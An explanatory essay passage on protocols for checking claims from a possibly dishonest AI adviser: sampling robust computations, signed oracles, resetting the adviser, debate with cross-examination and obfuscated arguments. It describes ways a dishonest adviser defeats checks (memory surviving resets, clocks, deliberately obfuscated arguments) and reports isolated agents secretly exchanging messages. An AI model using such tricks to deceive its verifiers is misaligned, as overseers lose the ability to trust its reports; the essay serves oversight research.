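They also prove that robustness alone can't remove this drawback for a public checker that uses no randomness and consults the clerk only a few times, if the public set-up information is much shorter than the input. Suppose every letter objects, and the checker accepts a proof that most do. The checker looks at the same few letters every time it is given that proof. If all the other letters had supported the bypass, it would have received the same answers and still accepted, although the claim would have been false. The proof of the full theorem is more complicated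 because the clerk's answers must be fixed before anyone generates the set-up information.

### How often real advice is robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when a claim rests on human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that a few changed answers could reverse wouldn't mean much. They also suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people.

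This is convincing for votes, averages and scores, but much less so for claims that nothing is wrong, which are often the ones people most want to check. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 400 clauses and the majority decides. The majority vote protects the result against occasional slips, but a dishonest adviser can hide a bad clause by falsifying three of the 2,000 opinions. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, the verifier would have to check about 1,260 opinions, over three times the number of clauses. Adding lawyers makes this worse, because the share of opinions the adviser must falsify falls from 1 in 400 with one lawyer towards 1 in 800. Finer measures of how easily an output flips, such as fractional block sensitivity, don't help with a claim that any single bad clause makes false.

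Sampling can still support a weaker conclusion. If the adviser's record shows no bad clauses and the verifier finds none in 299 random checks, the verifier has good evidence that at most 1% of a long contract's clauses are bad. That may not be enough for a client who could be ruined by one bad clause.

Even with a vote, the verifier may not know how many errors it would take to change the result. If 49.9% of the letters object, the adviser can produce a false majority by misreporting just over 0.1% of them, and 299 checks would catch this only about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues require a computation to be robust on every input, and a majority vote isn't, because some votes are close. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input in question, but the verifier still has to know that this vote isn't close.

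She can protect herself by requiring a margin, such as accepting only records in which at least 51% of the letters are objections. Any record that supports a false claim must then be wrong about at least 1% of the letters. However, an honest adviser can't prove a true claim when only 50.5% are objections.

An honest adviser can also fail these checks. In the theory, the adviser can consult the oracle as often as it needs. If the oracle is the clerk, he would have to read all 100,000 letters, which sampling was meant to avoid. A real adviser would probably have to predict his answers instead, and the verifier in these protocols rejects after a single wrong one. An adviser that predicts 99.9% of the clerk's answers correctly would have only about a 74% chance of passing 299 checks.

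With the hash-tree version, she could instead check 650 entries and accept up to two mistakes. The same adviser would then pass about 97% of the time, while a record with 1% of its entries wrong would pass about 4% of the time. Whether an honest adviser can get a true claim accepted therefore depends on how well it predicts people, which these theorems don't address.

There is little experimental evidence so far. In a test by Guan and colleagues, the verifier consulted the oracle about 76 times to check a computation that consulted it up to 67 million times. But the oracle was a program that classifies handwritten digits, and the output was a majority vote, so the test can't show how often real advice is robust. Chen and colleagues list that as an open question.

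### Oracles with structure and oracles that sign

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that doesn't need robustness. It assumes that the oracle's answers fit a low-degree polynomial and that the oracle will evaluate this polynomial at any point. The adviser commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question and F(i) is its answer. If all the answers are right, the adviser can choose F so that F(u) equals the oracle's value at G(u) for every number u, including numbers that don't correspond to any question. The verifier picks u at random, has the adviser reveal G(u) and F(u), and consults the oracle once to check F(u).

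If any answer is false, F differs from the correct polynomial and can agree with it at only a small fraction of points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 128-bit numbers, they agree at no more than 100 million of more than 10³⁸ points. Guan and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE also holds with an oracle if the parties can query a low-degree polynomial that extends its answers.

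Any database can be put in this form, but someone the verifier trusts must then compute the polynomial's values. A lawyer can't compute them for her own opinions. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Such a model might replace the lawyer, but the proof would then be about the model's predictions rather than her opinions.

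A lawyer can, however, sign her opinions with a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. Chiesa and colleagues and, independently, Goldwasser and Kalai consider oracles that sign each answer together with its question. The adviser collects the signed answers, then gives a short proof that it has a complete record in which every signature is valid and the answers lead to the claimed output. To prove a false claim, it would have to forge a signature or break the cryptography behind the proof.

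This works even for the contract with 400 clauses, where a single opinion can reverse the result. The verifier doesn't have to consult the lawyer at all, and in Goldwasser and Kalai's version anyone can check the proof without a secret key. But the lawyer still has to judge and sign all 400 clauses once, so signatures only save her from repeating her judgments. They are most useful when the answers already exist or take little work to produce, as with a database.

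The verifier must also trust the signer to keep the key safe and to sign only genuine answers. If the lawyer's opinions vary from day to day, the adviser could keep asking until it gets a favorable one. This problem does not arise in the theory, which assumes that an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

Signatures can also protect confidential information. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an employer who wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, without seeing the medical records behind a physician's judgment. They prove that without signatures, no protocol can keep such information hidden in every case, even if the verifier has time to repeat the whole computation. Adding an opposed adviser doesn't change this. With signed judgments, the adviser can prove the result without revealing the records.

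### The verifier needs a description of the task

In all these single-adviser protocols, the verifier has a description of what the adviser is supposed to compute, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. She lacks only the time to do it herself. In the bypass example, the council could have written the procedure. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a similar protocol could work without such a description.

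People who consult a more knowledgeable adviser are often in that position. Suppose a company asks whether a merger is wise, and the adviser's answer draws on patterns in thousands of earlier mergers. Perhaps nobody has expressed those patterns as questions an accountant could answer, and even the adviser may be unable to do so.

The adviser could propose its own procedure, with 10,000 questions for accountants and a rule for combining their answers. If the result is robust, the company can check by sampling that the procedure recommends the merger. But it still has to decide whether following that recommendation is wise, because a dishonest adviser could design a procedure that gives the answer it wants even when every accountant answers correctly. An opposing adviser might point this out, but the company would then have to judge a debate about the procedure.

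## What resetting the adviser between questions adds

In the two-stage version of the bypass example, the adviser had to send a checksum of its records so that it couldn't change them after hearing the verifier's questions. If the adviser is an AI system, the verifier may have a simpler way to hold it to one account. She saves the system's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another question. The restored system has no trace of the first question, so that question can't affect its second answer. She couldn't do this with a human expert, who would remember the first question.

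Cryptographers call resetting the adviser between questions *rewinding*. The verifier asks the adviser different questions, each from the same saved state, and checks whether the answers are consistent with each other, rather than repeating one question to see whether the answers agree.

### A claimed three-colouring

Suppose a conference has three time slots, and sessions that share a speaker can't be in the same slot. In a graph of this problem, each node is a session, each link joins two sessions that share a speaker, and each colour is a time slot. The adviser claims to have a valid colouring, in which linked nodes always have different colours. The verifier picks a link at random, asks for the colours of the two nodes it joins, and rejects the claim if they match.

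In an ordinary conversation, the adviser can pass this test by answering "red" and then "blue" whichever link she picks, even if it has no colouring.

To prevent this, she restores the same saved state before each question. She also words the questions identically apart from the name of the node, so the adviser can't tell which one she asked first. Each answer then depends only on the saved state and the node, so the adviser is in effect answering from a table of colours that was already fixed when she picked the link.

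If every pair of four sessions, A to D, shares a speaker, three slots aren't enough. Any table the adviser uses therefore fails on at least one of the six links between sessions. For example, a table with A red, B blue, C green and D red fails on the link between A and D. Each round checks one link at random, so it has at least a 1 in 6 chance of exposing the false claim that three slots are enough. The adviser has less than a 5% chance of passing 17 rounds.

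The same reasoning applies to any network. Resetting forces the adviser to stick to one table, but the chance of finding a rare error in any one round can still be tiny. If a network has a million links and the table fails on only one, the verifier needs about three million rounds to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the network has 300,000 nodes, she could instead ask for the colour of every node in 300,000 questions and check the links herself.

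### Making a single error show up everywhere

A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, deals with rare errors by having the adviser answer from a much larger table. The table encodes the colouring so that one bad link affects a large share of the entries.

One encoding uses odd and even counts. The verifier tosses a coin for each link, keeps the links that come up heads, and asks whether the number of bad links among them is odd or even. For a valid colouring the number is always zero, which is even. If there are any bad links, the number is odd exactly half the time, because whatever the other tosses were, the toss for the last bad link decides whether the total is odd or even. One bad link in a million is therefore as easy to detect as 100,000.

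A dishonest adviser will of course answer "even" every time. The verifier therefore needs to test whether its answers describe a real colouring. She treats the colouring as a list of facts that may be true or false, such as "node 7 is red", with three facts for each node. She can ask whether an odd number of the facts in some set are true. She can also name a set of pairs of facts and ask whether an odd number of the pairs have both facts true. Asking about bad links is a question of this kind, since a bad link is a pair such as "node 7 is red" and "node 12 is red". The test has three parts, and she resets the adviser before every question:

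1. She runs the linearity test from the lamp example on the answers about facts and on the answers about pairs. The test requires answers that don't depend on earlier questions, and the resets ensure this.
2. She draws two random sets of facts, S and T, and asks about each. She then asks about all the pairs that combine a fact from S with one from T. The number of such pairs with both facts true is the number of true facts in S times the number in T, so it should be odd only if both of those are odd.
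3. She asks about the bad links among a random selection, and puts similar questions to check that each node has exactly one colour.

In the last two parts, she replaces each question that isn't completely random with two that are and adds their answers, as she did to recover the lamp's state at a chosen setting. The adviser therefore can't prepare special false answers for the questions that matter most. If no valid colouring exists, the adviser fails one of these checks with a probability that doesn't shrink as the network grows, so a fixed number of questions is enough for any network.

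But the questions are very long, because one question may list millions of pairs. Other encodings avoid this problem by using low-degree polynomials, as sum-check does. According to the PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, every true claim in NP has a proof of reasonable length that the verifier can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. A correct proof always passes, and if the claim is false, any supposed proof fails at least half the time.

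If the adviser can send the whole encoded table, the verifier doesn't need to reset anything, because a written table can't change. Resetting is useful when the table is too long to send. Guan and colleagues point out that the adviser doesn't have to write the table out. Its saved state already determines every entry, so it can compute just the entries the verifier asks for.

### Provers in separate rooms

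Theorists first obtained this effect with several provers who couldn't communicate, a model that Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced in 1988. It resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The verifier asks one prover for the colour at one end of a link and the other prover for the colour at the other end. The provers could agree beforehand that one will always say red and the other always blue, so she must sometimes ask both about the same node to check that their answers match. A single adviser that she resets gives the same answer to the same question, so she doesn't need this check.

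The theorem MIP = NEXP states that a verifier with such provers can check exactly the claims in NEXP. For example, nobody could write down a colouring of a network with 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, but provers with enough computing power could answer questions about an encoding of the colouring.

Guan and colleagues prove that a verifier who can reset one adviser can check exactly the same claims as a verifier who questions separate provers. Any protocol with separate provers works with one resettable adviser, and its soundness error stays the same. Converting a resettable-adviser protocol to one with two provers raises the bound on the error. One prover answers all the questions, and the other answers one of them, chosen at random, to check that the first isn't adapting its answers to earlier questions. If the original protocol asks 80 questions and has a soundness error of 1/3, the bound rises to over 99%.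 Three runs with a resettable adviser bring the bound down to about 4%, whereas the two-prover version needs about 360 runs to bring it below 5%.

The equivalence between the two models holds relative to every oracle, but MIP = NEXP fails relative to some. The contract with 400 clauses shows the difficulty. In the colouring test, the verifier knew without seeing the colouring that the number of bad links should be even. But if she asks whether an odd number of clauses in a random half of the contract are enforceable, the right answer depends on about 200 of the lawyer's opinions. Resetting makes the adviser stick to one list of opinions, but if that list is wrong only about clause 212, she has to ask the lawyer about clause 212 to find out.

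### Cross-examining a saved copy

Adding an opponent gets around this limit. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe research at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles before a judge who didn't know the subject. The dishonest debater often avoided refutation by using a term ambiguously. In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. "The iceberg's displacement" could mean that of the ice alone, which does increase but doesn't make the water spill, or that of the ice and air together, which would make the water spill if it increased but doesn't increase. When the honest debater attacks either step of the argument, the dishonest one adopts the meaning that makes that step true.

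The team's solution was *cross-examination*. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment it made the argument, what "the iceberg" means. The copy doesn't know which step she will challenge. If it says "only the ice", she challenges the inference that water will spill. If it says "the ice and the air", she challenges the claim that the displacement increases. She can ask the question about ten times and choose which reply to show the judge, so an opponent whose replies vary is likely to give her a contradiction to quote.

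Cross-examination also extends the halving game to computations whose states are too large for the judge to read. In the bank example, both sides could state the whole balance at each midpoint. With a larger state, a debater can only describe it loosely, and the opponent may be unable to tell which half contains the error. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask a saved copy of the debater for any single bit of any intermediate state. Each copy answers as the debater would have at the start of the debate, so the answers fix a complete record of the computation, which the opponent can use to narrow the dispute to one wrong step. Barnes and colleagues conclude that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Unlike MIP = NEXP, this result holds relative to any oracle, provided the debaters really compete.

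The honest debater must also be able to predict how the opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues provide for this by having the same model play both sides. They also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano acknowledge in *Debate update* that much depends on this assumption. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the verifier may use randomness when checking the proof. With such debaters, cross-examination still prevents a common way of cheating, but it doesn't let the judge check very large arguments.

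Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team designed two substitutes. If an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters can replay the debate from the original statement. Alternatively, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement answers the same question. The opponent's teammate then wins the debate by correctly guessing which answer came from the person who had seen less. The team hadn't tried the second version when it published the idea. Its evidence that cross-examination helps is also informal and comes from a few debates in which the method looked promising.

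Training could be unstable too. A dishonest debater does best when it is unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies, and all of them are copies of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must choose the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They think the game has no equilibrium.

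### Rewindable interactive proofs

Guan and colleagues use resets to check claims that rest on human judgment, without relying on an honest opponent. In a *rewindable interactive proof*, the verifier can return the adviser to any earlier point in the conversation and continue from there. Soundness covers only advisers whose replies depend solely on the conversation up to the restored point and on what the verifier asks next. This guarantee is weaker than usual because it doesn't protect the verifier against an adviser she can't really reset.

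Their protocol applies to robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction e of the oracle's answers change. It works as follows:

1. The adviser carries out the computation and encodes a record of every step, including each oracle answer. It keeps this record instead of sending it.
2. The verifier checks that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. Whenever she needs a symbol of the record, she restores the adviser to the moment when it had just fixed the record, and asks for that symbol alone.
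3. She picks about 1.8/e of the oracle's answers at random, recovers them and the questions they belong to from the record, and puts those questions to the oracle herself.

Again, the output can be false only if more than a fraction e of the recorded answers are wrong. If e = 1%, she checks 180 answers, and the chance that she finds none of the wrong ones is at most one in six. The other steps add at most another one in six, so the total chance of error in one run is at most 1/3, however much computing power the adviser has. Three runs reduce this bound to about 4%.

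The number of judgments she checks depends only on e, whereas in the checksum protocol it also depends on the number of stages. Her computing time is roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/e. Before the first run, however, she has to process the description of the computation, which takes about as long as the computation itself, excluding the oracle's work. She can reuse the result for new inputs, so the method suits a procedure applied to many cases. The honest adviser's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation.

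In the team's test on handwritten digits, the oracle was a program that saw six pixels of an image and said whether it took them to show a particular digit. The computation asked it about many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote. For each size of computation, the median results were:

| Oracle answers used by the computation | Answers the verifier checked | Time to run the computation | Verifier's time |
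|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms |
| 65,536 | 76 | 0.015 ms | 0.69 ms |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms |

The number of checks barely changed with the size of the computation, and the chance of accepting a false output was always below one in a trillion. Checking became faster than computing once the computation needed about seven million oracle answers. That figure would be much lower in practice, because the team had stored the oracle's answers in advance and could look each one up in less than a billionth of a second. If a person needed a minute for each judgment, checking with 76 judgments would take just over an hour, which is faster than doing any computation that needed more than 76.

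The experiment needed few checks partly because of the choice of images. The team selected 50 for which the vote wasn't close, and typically about 31% of the answers would have had to change to alter a result. With a tolerance of 1%, the same level of certainty would take about 2,800 checks. Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated these majorities from her own sample, as the council could with its letters. The experiment didn't include the more complicated computations for which she would need an adviser.

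The adviser took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly, although this ratio would be smaller if the oracle were slow. The analysis also ignores the work of saving and restoring the adviser. Restoring a real model means copying its state, which the protocol requires before every question.

Resets save the adviser some work. When Guan and colleagues used them to replace the cryptography in Flock, an existing proof system for ordinary computations, the adviser produced proofs about twice as fast. It no longer had to compute fingerprints of its records, and the system could use weaker security settings. Weaker settings were enough because the verifier sees every attempt in a conversation, whereas an adviser that sends a cryptographic proof can try many false versions in private first.

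### Whether a reset really erases everything

A single bit of memory that survives the reset is enough to defeat the colouring test. When the bit is 0, the adviser answers "red" and changes it to 1. When the bit is 1, it answers "blue" and changes it back to 0. Guan and colleagues state that their guarantee fails if a dishonest adviser has any storage outside the saved state. For an AI agent, that storage could be a file, a database or a web page it can edit. The adviser can also use a clock to tell the two questions apart if the second usually comes longer after the saved moment than the first.

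The saved state must also include the adviser's source of randomness. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the random number generator keeps running through a reset, the adviser can use its position to work out how many questions have already been asked.

Uncontrolled randomness can also make an honest adviser fail. Swapping red and blue throughout a valid colouring produces another valid colouring. If an honest adviser chose between the two afresh after each reset, it might give one node's colour from the original and its neighbour's from the swapped version. The two colours could then match, and the verifier would reject a true claim. The adviser has to choose one colouring before the verifier saves its state, or use a rule that always produces the same colouring.

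Running several copies of the saved state at once is quicker than restoring one copy repeatedly, but the copies must then have no way to communicate. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages.

These conditions concern the machine and its connections, so an engineer can inspect them without trusting anything the adviser says. This is an advantage over debate, which depends on one of the advisers arguing for the truth. But the advantage helps only a verifier who controls the machine. Guan and colleagues have in mind a developer who is training a model, for example to decide which laws a company has broken, and wants to check its answers without paying an expert to read hundreds of pages. A customer who opens a new chat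 with a commercial model has to trust that the provider carried nothing over from the last chat.

### A fixed answer can still be false

Even a perfect reset settles the three-colouring claim only because the adviser claims that a valid colouring exists. Any table that passes on every link proves this.

Suppose instead that the conference is over, and the adviser claims to report which slot each session was in. It could swap the morning and afternoon sessions in the real timetable. Sessions with a shared speaker would still be in different slots, so the false timetable would pass the check on every link. Encoding the table wouldn't help, because there would be no bad link to magnify. If the keynote was in the morning, the adviser would say it was in the afternoon, and would give the same answer after every reset.

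## Whether an honest opponent can find the flaw in a long argument

An opponent who had been at the conference could expose the swapped timetable by naming one session, such as the keynote. Debate depends on the honest side being able to identify a specific false part like this. A strong reason to think the argument is false somewhere isn't enough, because the verifier only has time to examine one part of it. Experiments with human debaters suggest that a skilled liar can build arguments whose false part the honest side can't find.

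### The physics debates

Barnes and colleagues, the OpenAI team that devised cross-examination, used physics debates to test whether people could get correct answers out of experts. They took the questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful reasoning but little calculation. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

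Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with a new one. The team changed the rules each time it found a trick that worked, and Barnes and Christiano list the changes:

| What the dishonest debater did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Steered the debate away from weak points | Both sides state short claims, and the debate moves to one disputed claim |
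| Made true claims that together suggested something false | The other side can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Used a term in two senses | The other side can cross-examine a saved copy |
| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next question costs points |
| Claimed 99.99% certainty when 98% was right, and so won 98% of the time | Points depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

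In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Barnes explained why debaters lose points when they choose a question. An honest debater wins the points back by following the opponent's mistake down to something obviously wrong, while a dishonest debater finds no mistake and keeps losing points. But this gives the honest debater an advantage only if they know where the mistake is.

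In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was sure that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted further. On the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step. The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge who compared the two cases as a whole. But the team wanted judges to decide one small claim, because judges can't be expected to weigh whole arguments on subjects they don't understand.

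### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano use the term *obfuscated argument* for a long argument that has a few wrong steps and reaches a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes and is far too large to factor by any known practical method. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has some. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number X, and argues:

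1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of these claims must be false. The example works only if both claims are limited to numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. One factor is below the square root and the other is above it, so without the limit the opponent could use this fact to find a false claim. For instance, if X is below the square root, the second claim must be false. With the limit, only the smaller factor is in range, so exactly one claim is false.

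To find the flaw, the opponent has to know which of the two claims is false. For 2,021, whose square root is just under 45, the claims might be that it has no prime factor from 2 to 22 and none from 23 to 44. The second is false, because 2,021 is 43 × 47. An opponent who could always tell which half was false could keep halving the range until only 43 was left. The same method would find a factor of RSA-2048 after about a thousand answers. Nobody can feasibly factor RSA-2048, so no opponent can reliably tell which half is false.

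A dishonest debater can do something similar for any false claim F without relying on a famous hard problem. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that neither side can settle, then argues in two steps that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. In formal logic, "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second step is false if A is true, and otherwise only the first step is false.

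If the opponent challenges A, the debater brings in another unsettled statement, B, and defends A with two new steps, "if B then A" and the claim that A follows from that step. Both steps are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. The debater can defend "if A then F" in the same way. After 13 rounds, the argument has 8,192 steps, exactly one of which is false. To find it, the opponent has to settle 13 statements correctly, and an opponent who guesses has a 1 in 8,192 chance.

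In ordinary language, the debater chooses sub-claims that an honest person might make. Each is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano give such arguments for the iceberg problem and for two others, about a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws other than checking every statement.

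### What the judge sees

Random checks rarely find a single false step in a long argument. If one of 10,000 steps is false, checking 100 of them at random will find it 1% of the time.

Suppose instead that the adviser is honest and gives a sound argument of 10,000 steps. A dishonest opponent claims that there is an error somewhere but says it can't find it. The judge hears almost the same exchange as before, with one side asking her to trust a long argument and the other insisting that it contains a mistake. If she checks 100 steps, they all pass. They would also have all passed 99% of the time in the case where the adviser was dishonest. If she first thought the two cases were equally likely, she should now give the argument a 50.25% chance of being sound.

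The judge can't solve this with a fixed rule about vague objections. If an opponent who can't name the flaw loses, obfuscated arguments win and the debate is no longer sound. The debate is no longer complete if a vague objection is enough to win, because then no long argument can succeed, even a true one.

The judge can tell the cases apart if she knows that the opponent would have found any flaw. In the bank example, an opponent that has run the program can name the first wrong balance, so its failure to name one is good evidence that the balances are right. Barnes and Christiano don't expect RSA-2048 itself to defeat a debate, for a similar reason. The honest debater can prove that the test for factors works, and may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor. On other subjects, the honest side may know only from experience that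 an argument is suspicious. A physicist, for example, may feel that an approach makes a problem needlessly messy but be unable to show a layperson why.

Banning long arguments in which every step matters would also rule out true ones. Barnes and Christiano also wrote out parts of the honest arguments for comparison. With less than half of each argument written out, there were already around 30 statements, and an error in any one of many of them could undermine the conclusion. Where the two sides had reached their final statements, the largest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%, so the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. The judge also can't insist that debaters argue from their real reasons, because an honest expert who relies on intuition has to build a different argument for a layperson too.

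The experiments are weak evidence about how often this happens. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can produce such arguments in general. The team had written several and judged by eye that people could get good at it with practice. She said a dishonest argument about mechanics might look a bit suspicious to her, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. The examples do show that the problem isn't confined to cryptography.

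### Debaters with limited computing power

The theorems about debate and cross-examination assume unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real advisers to have. Researchers hoped instead that advisers would understand a subject well enough to find the part of an enormous argument that mattered without working through all of it, and could show the judge only that part.

Obfuscated arguments undermine that hope. The halving game can reduce an argument of 2⁶⁰ steps to a single step in 60 questions, but only if the opponent knows each time which half contains the error. An opponent that doesn't know has to search, and one that can check 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, can cover only about a millionth of the argument.

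Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources. This is why, in their analogy with complexity theory, debate with cross-examination can settle only problems in MA, rather than NEXP, when the debaters are limited to polynomial time. The adviser's argument corresponds to the short proof that MA requires, and the search for errors corresponds to the randomised checker.

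Barnes and Christiano point out that debaters with enough computing power to check every step could instead write out their arguments in full and have a model trained to imitate human judges look for flaws. Debate can still save human time, because a person would need to check only the disputed step.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, turn this saving into a theorem. Theirs is the protocol for polynomial-time debaters that Holland and colleagues describe. When human judgments don't vary, it works like this:

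1. The adviser writes out every step of a computation, including a prediction of each human judgment it uses.
2. The opponent goes through the record and names a step that is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, asking a person at most one question, and rejects the claim if the step is wrong.

For a computation of T steps, an honest debater needs work roughly proportional to T log T to win, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not depend on T. For the contract with 400 clauses, the lawyer gives only one opinion in a debate, compared with at least 380 when she had a single adviser.

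Obfuscated arguments fail because every step must be small enough for a person to judge. An adviser can't state "RSA-2048 has no factor below X" as one step. It would have to write out the divisions, and there could be more than 10³⁰⁰ of them. If a written argument has only 10,000 steps, the opponent can check them all. The adviser may also propose a solution, such as a plan, and write out an argument that it will work, so that the opponent only has to check the argument.

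Human judgments often vary, so a second version has the adviser predict probabilities. In one example, the adviser reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude those with clear flaws. It might predict that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the opponent disputes this, the verifier asks a sample of raters and compares their answers with the prediction.

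The guarantee then depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the result is to the human answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result can change by at most K times that amount. The number of judgments needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument, though it can still be very large. With K = 1, the verifier in the paper's protocol uses about 20 million samples to test a prediction to within 1/600. A practical protocol would have to use far fewer samples and accept a weaker guarantee. The team also used a computer to check a version of the proof with different constants.

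Brown-Cohen and colleagues name a more basic limitation, which is that the models must be able to write out their reasoning in a form people could check in full, given enough time. The models must also predict human judgments very accurately, which the team concedes may be asking too much. After training, no person takes part. Users trust the adviser's answer if the opponent finds no fault with it, so they depend entirely on the opponent's ability to find errors.

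### Steps that only a machine can judge

Even if a human-checkable version of an argument always exists, it may be far too long to check in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post by members of the same team, considers a reason to think such a version always exists. If human judgment and the model's reasoning are both computations, a standard assumption in computer science implies that the human version needs at most polynomially more steps. But if the human version takes the square of the number of steps, a million machine steps become a trillion.

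The post models this situation with a human oracle, which gives human judgments, and a machine oracle, which gives the model's intuitions. Either can respond "I don't know", but the machine oracle can answer every question the human one can, and more. People can check a machine answer only by breaking it down into many human judgments.

Suppose an argument uses 10,000 machine answers, each of which takes 10,000 human steps to justify. The full argument has 100 million steps. Debate seems to reduce this to about 20,000, because the adviser writes down the 10,000 answers, the opponent picks one that is wrong, and the adviser justifies only that one.

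The shortcut fails if the adviser bases its argument on questions to which the machine oracle answers "I don't know". The adviser can make up answers to all 10,000 questions, perhaps with only one wrong. The opponent knows no more than the adviser, so it may have to work through the full justification of every answer, which would again take 100 million steps.

The opponent might defend against this by testing whether the adviser can answer questions of that kind. It makes up a similar question, whose answer it already knows but keeps hidden, and puts it to a fresh copy of the adviser. In the RSA example, it could choose two primes, multiply them, and ask which half of the range contains a factor. An adviser that only pretends to know will often be wrong, and the opponent can prove the error.

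This doesn't work for every question. For the proof-of-work puzzles used in cryptocurrencies, making up a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. The copy might also say "I don't know" to the made-up question, while the adviser still claims to know the answer to the real one. The opponent would then have to show that the two questions are equally hard, and the team had no useful way to define that similarity. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) instead restrict the adviser to arguments that tolerate small errors.

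### Being right without a checkable argument

Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or calculation. The other is learning from data, as when someone recognises a pattern after seeing many examples. Debate suits the first much better, because an opponent can attack individual steps in a chain of reasoning.

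A mechanic who hears an engine and says a bearing is failing may be right nine times out of ten, but have little proof to offer a customer except her record. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's reasoning becomes much longer when she has to explain it without her usual concepts. She may also trust those concepts because they have worked before, rather than because she can derive them from anything simpler.

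In principle, two advisers could debate a record of how well a rule of thumb worked on each training example. As Barnes described it to Filan, one adviser would state how well the rule had worked on each half of the data, the opponent would challenge one half, and they would repeat this until a single case remained. But a model that has learned a rule efficiently won't have kept such a record, so neither side could debate well this way. Barnes and Christiano therefore see a need for other ways to trust what models learn from data.

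The team deliberately kept knowledge of this kind out of the physics experiments. They had tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies. Videos clearly show what happens, but the debaters and experimenters couldn't easily find a convincing explanation of why, so the team looked for other questions. Obfuscated arguments therefore caused trouble even on problems the team chose because the debaters could explain the answers.

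## Whether arguments that tolerate small errors escape the problem

An opponent that can't find the one false step in a 100-step argument can still say that each step has a 1% chance of being false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues base *prover-estimator debate* on such estimates. The opponent gives a probability for each step instead of having to name the false one, and the adviser has to say which probability is wrong.

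### The rules of prover-estimator debate

The theory calls the adviser the prover and its opponent the *estimator*. A debate starts from a claim and goes as follows:

1. The adviser says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. A computer draws "true" or "false" with that probability, and the adviser earns a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer.
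2. The adviser says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The computer draws "true" or "false" for every sub-claim with those probabilities and works out whether the claim would be true if the draws were correct. It scores the estimator's probability for the claim against this result.
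5. The adviser chooses one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that sub-claim in place of the claim.
6. Once a sub-claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the computer scores the estimator's probability against the person's judgment.

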